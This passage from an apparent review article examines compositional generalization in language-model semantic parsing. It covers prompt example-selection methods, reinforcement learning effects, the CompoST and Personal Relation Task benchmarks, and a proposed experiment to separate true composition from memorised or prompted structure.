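These results don't show that size harms composition in particular. When Qiu and colleagues cut CFQ's training set to 1,000 examples, larger fine-tuned T5 models did worse on the random split too. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

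In-context learning results depended heavily on the choice of examples. On CFQ, PaLM 540B scored 54.8% on the random split and 8.0% on the MCD splits when BM25, a standard word-matching method, picked the training questions most like the test question. Picking examples whose programs shared parent-child pairs with the correct program raised the scores to 74.6% and 21.7%, but a real system can't do this because it doesn't have the correct program.

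### Putting the needed structures in the prompt

Levy and colleagues looked for a practical substitute. Bogin and colleagues had found that parsers fail on local structures missing from training, so Levy and colleagues tried to include as many of the needed structures as possible in the prompt. Their method, Cover-LS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune T5 on the training set and let it predict one or more candidate programs for the test question.
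2. List all the local structures in these candidates, from largest to smallest.
3. Take the first structure on the list and find the training example that contains it and has the most similar question.
4. Add this example to the prompt, and cross off every structure that it contains.
5. Remove all examples with the same template from the pool, and go to the next structure on the list.
6. If the list runs out before the prompt is full, start again with the whole list.

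A wrong predicted program may still contain most of the right pieces. A simpler version, Cover-Utt, covers the words of the question instead and needs no prediction.

The table compares Codex's scores across different ways of choosing 24 examples. Each score comes from three runs with 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Prompt examples | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, TMCD | GeoQuery, length | SM-CalFlow-CS, 32 mixed | COVR-10 |
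|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.7 | 42.0 | 30.7 | 2.0 | 69.4 |
| Most similar questions | 78.0 | 71.8 | 64.3 | 50.3 | 61.8 |
| Cover the words | 82.1 | 77.8 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Cover predicted structures | 85.3 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 64.4 |
| Cover the correct program's structures | 81.2 | 82.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 83.2 |

On every split in the table, choosing examples to cover structures helped more than choosing examples with similar questions. Four examples chosen by Cover-LS were about as useful as 24 chosen by similarity.

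On COVR-10, the ten hard grammar splits, fine-tuned T5 gets most programs wrong, so it often predicted the wrong structures. When the researchers used the correct program's structures instead, Codex's score rose from 64.4% to 83.2%. No example in the pool contains the held-out combinations, so Codex cannot have copied them from the prompt. It must have built them from smaller pieces or drawn on similarly nested code in its pre-training data.

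On SM-CalFlow-CS, Codex did much better when the pool of examples included mixed requests. With 32 in the pool, it got 69.7% of the mixed test requests right when the examples were chosen to cover the words in the request. With none in the pool, it still got 35.3% right by that method, and 17.0% when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the request.

Missing structures remained a sign of difficulty. Levy and colleagues found that missing structures were most common in the questions Codex got wrong both when its prompt contained similar examples and when it contained examples chosen to cover the question's structures. Fine-tuned T5 also did worst on these questions.

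Drozdov and colleagues (2022) use a related method in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* to try to cover the parts of the sentence's syntactic parse. Levy and colleagues note that the method relies heavily on hand-picked examples.

Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt can also make a model generalize worse. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned T5 with three example programs added to each training question. When they used the most similar examples, T5 learned to copy large pieces of them, and its score on GeoQuery's template splits fell from 83.8% to 54.7%. When they instead chose training prompts that covered only single symbols and used Cover-LS at test time, T5 scored 85.9%.

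### Covering a question without predicting its program

*Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* dispenses with the predicted program. A pre-trained network represents each word of a question as a list of numbers that depends on the context. The method, Set-BSR, then looks for a set Z of examples in which every word x of the test question has a close match:

```
coverage(question, Z) = sum over words x in the question of
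                        max over examples z in Z of
                        (closest match to x among the words of z)
```

Suppose the request is to add a meeting with Jim and his manager tomorrow, and three candidates match its main words as follows:

| Candidate | meeting | manager | tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| B: an appointment with Jim tomorrow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
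| C: a review with Doug and his boss | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Ranking the examples one at a time puts A and B first, but together they cover only 2.2 because B adds no coverage beyond A's. A and C cover 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.9. Set-BSR adds whichever example raises the coverage most, so it picks A and then C, which shows the model how to look up a manager.

The table gives exact match for Codex with eight examples, chosen either by overall similarity or by Set-BSR.

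| Dataset | Similarity: random | Similarity: compositional | Relative gap (%) | Set-BSR: random | Set-BSR: compositional | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, template | 74.1 | 39.5 | 47 | 84.7 | 62.4 | 26 |
| Overnight, template | 67.7 | 17.1 | 75 | 69.5 | 41.4 | 40 |
| GeoQuery, template | 86.8 | 68.4 | 21 | 91.1 | 86.6 | 5 |
| SM-CalFlow-CS, mixed | 54.7 | 11.9 | 78 | 75.7 | 61.2 | 19 |

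Both sides of the table use the same model, test questions and pool. On Overnight, changing only the eight examples more than doubled the compositional score and hardly affected the random one. A score of 17.1% therefore reflects the selection method as much as Codex's ability to combine parts. The same is true of the relative gap, which nearly disappears on GeoQuery.

Better examples helped larger models more. On ATIS's template split, Set-BSR raised Codex's score by about 23 points and the much smaller GPT-Neo's by about 7.

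### What reinforcement learning changes

The most recent studies, from 2025 and 2026, used models released in 2024 and early 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores below are not estimates of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Fu and Liu compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Besides CFQ, where reinforcement learning added only a few points, they tested SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery. These are exact-match scores when the model earned a reward only for a completely correct program:

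| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 75.3 | 32.1 |

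Every score rose, but most rose by only 1 to 4 points. The fine-tuned scores on SCAN's length split are close to the 14.4% that Shaw and colleagues reported for T5-Base in 2020, although these models have over 30 times as many parameters. Progress on CFQ since 2020 has not extended to every kind of split.

Fu and Liu had Llama generate up to ten programs for each test question and checked whether any was correct, to see what the extra training had changed. The reinforcement learning in this table also gave partial credit for correct symbols and structure.

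| Test and training | First program correct (%) | Any of ten correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CFQ MCD3, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 83.3 |
| CFQ MCD3, with reinforcement | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| SCAN length, fine-tuned | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| SCAN length, with reinforcement | 23.9 | 24.4 |

With ten attempts, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the version trained with reinforcement learning almost disappeared. The fine-tuned model could already write most of the correct programs but often gave a wrong one first, and reinforcement learning mainly made the right one more likely to come first. It hardly increased how many new combinations the model could produce. On SCAN's length split, both versions failed on about three quarters of the commands even with ten attempts.

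Fu and Liu also looked at three-symbol sequences that appeared in the wrong programs but not in the correct ones. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the sequences from the fine-tuned models were more common in the training data than those from the models trained with reinforcement learning. The same bias towards frequent sequences led T5-11B to write `loc_2` after `river`. A model can therefore score low on a compositional split because of a bias learned in fine-tuning, even when it is able to write the right program.

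### CompoST: all the parts in the prompt

CompoST tests whether models can build a long database question from shorter ones. Schmidt and colleagues took connected groups of facts from DBpedia, a public database based on Wikipedia, and generated a question and a SPARQL query for each group and for every connected part of it. Two of the shorter questions are "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" Together they contain everything needed for the combined question "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent ..."

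Each of the three versions has 2,803 questions. The training questions use at most 75%, 50% or 25% of the relations in the full group, and the test set has the longest remaining questions. Schmidt and colleagues used F1, where 1 is perfect, to compare the answers that the predicted and correct queries return.

In a variant of the test, the prompt also includes up to ten shorter questions with their queries, which together contain every part of the answer. The last column gives the better of this variant's two results, with and without fine-tuning.

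| Relations in training questions | GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned: training questions | GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned: test questions | All parts in the prompt: test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Up to 50% | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Up to 25% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Supplying the parts helped most where the training questions were shortest, but even then the models scored only about half of the maximum. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to interpret questions systematically.

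The length and wording of the test questions weaken this conclusion. The longest questions are all in the test set, so it measures length as well as new combinations, and there is no model trained on equally long questions for comparison. Longer questions are also less clearly worded. In the combined question above, "and parent of Malia Obama" could describe either the spouse or the child. Both readings lead to Barack Obama here, but they need different queries, and for other families the answers would differ.

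Another problem with the results without fine-tuning is that the models hadn't mastered single relations, so their scores can't show whether they are able to combine them. On the version with the shortest training questions, the best prompted model reached an F1 of only 0.51 on questions with a single relation.

### Arbitrary letters in place of familiar symbols

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) made it much harder to succeed by remembering known programs. Their Personal Relation Task describes six people who are each other's friends, enemies, parents and children. The model then gets a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" In one version it must write the formula `friend(parent(amber))`, which is a small semantic parsing task, and in the other it must name the person.

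Both versions also have a variant that replaces the words with arbitrary letters. If Amber is `h`, parent is `k` and friend is `x`, the formula becomes `x(k(h))`. The model has to look up these assignments in the prompt, and it is very unlikely to have seen them in pre-training.

Each of five models answered 1,280 questions with two to five relations. Evelo and colleagues report an average of 66.1% for naming the person with letters, and the other three values follow from their published averages:

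| Task | Familiar names and words (%) | Arbitrary letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the formula | about 97 | about 93 |
| Name the person | about 94 | 66 |

The letters lowered formula scores by only 3 or 4 points, so memorised programs can explain little of the high scores. The models had much more trouble using the letters to find the right person. A group of 32 people, who saw only questions with two relations, found the formulas harder. They named the right person 82.8% of the time but got only 71.1% of the formulas right, and 53% of the formulas with letters.

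Longer questions were harder for the models. Across all four versions, the average score fell from 93.0% with two relations to 82.4% with five. GPT-4.1 lost about 5 points and Llama-3.3-70B almost 20. Evelo and colleagues also compared Qwen-2.5 with a variant that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. With five relations, the original scored 76.9% and the reasoning variant 89.1%.

However, the prompt also supplies structure. In Evelo and colleagues' sample prompt, the worked example is about the enemy of the friend of Amber, and the test question is about the friend of the enemy of Amber. Both have the same nesting, with the relations swapped. This resembles a test of familiar structures with new contents, on which models have usually done better than on new structures.

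### Telling three explanations apart

A high score on a compositional split can mean that the model learned to combine the parts, that it had seen the structure in pre-training, or that the prompt contained it. To separate these explanations, researchers could generate a new grammar with invented words in the sentences and invented symbols in the programs. They would hold out one pair of rules, as in COVR, and test the same model under several conditions:

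| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The examples contain both rules, but never together | Whether the model can build the new combination |
| The examples also contain the pair with other words | How much a supplied structure helps |
| The test uses the invented words only in familiar combinations | Whether the model has learned the words |
| The grammar stays the same, but with English words and ordinary function names | How much familiar vocabulary helps |

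If the new language had invented words but kept English word order and used nested functions for its programs, a model could still rely on structures it knows from English and from code. The grammar would therefore need an unfamiliar word order and notation as well. Researchers would also have to generate it after the model's pre-training and keep the test set private so that later models could not learn from it.

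Three studies each cover part of this experiment, but none combines an unfamiliar grammar with a held-out pair of rules and a check that the model has learned the parts. Kim and colleagues put invented words into COGS and checked whether T5 had learned them, but the sentences kept their English structure. The Personal Relation Task uses arbitrary program symbols, but its questions are in English and its sample prompt shows the required nesting. On COVR-10, no prompt could contain the held-out pair, but the words and function names were ordinary English.
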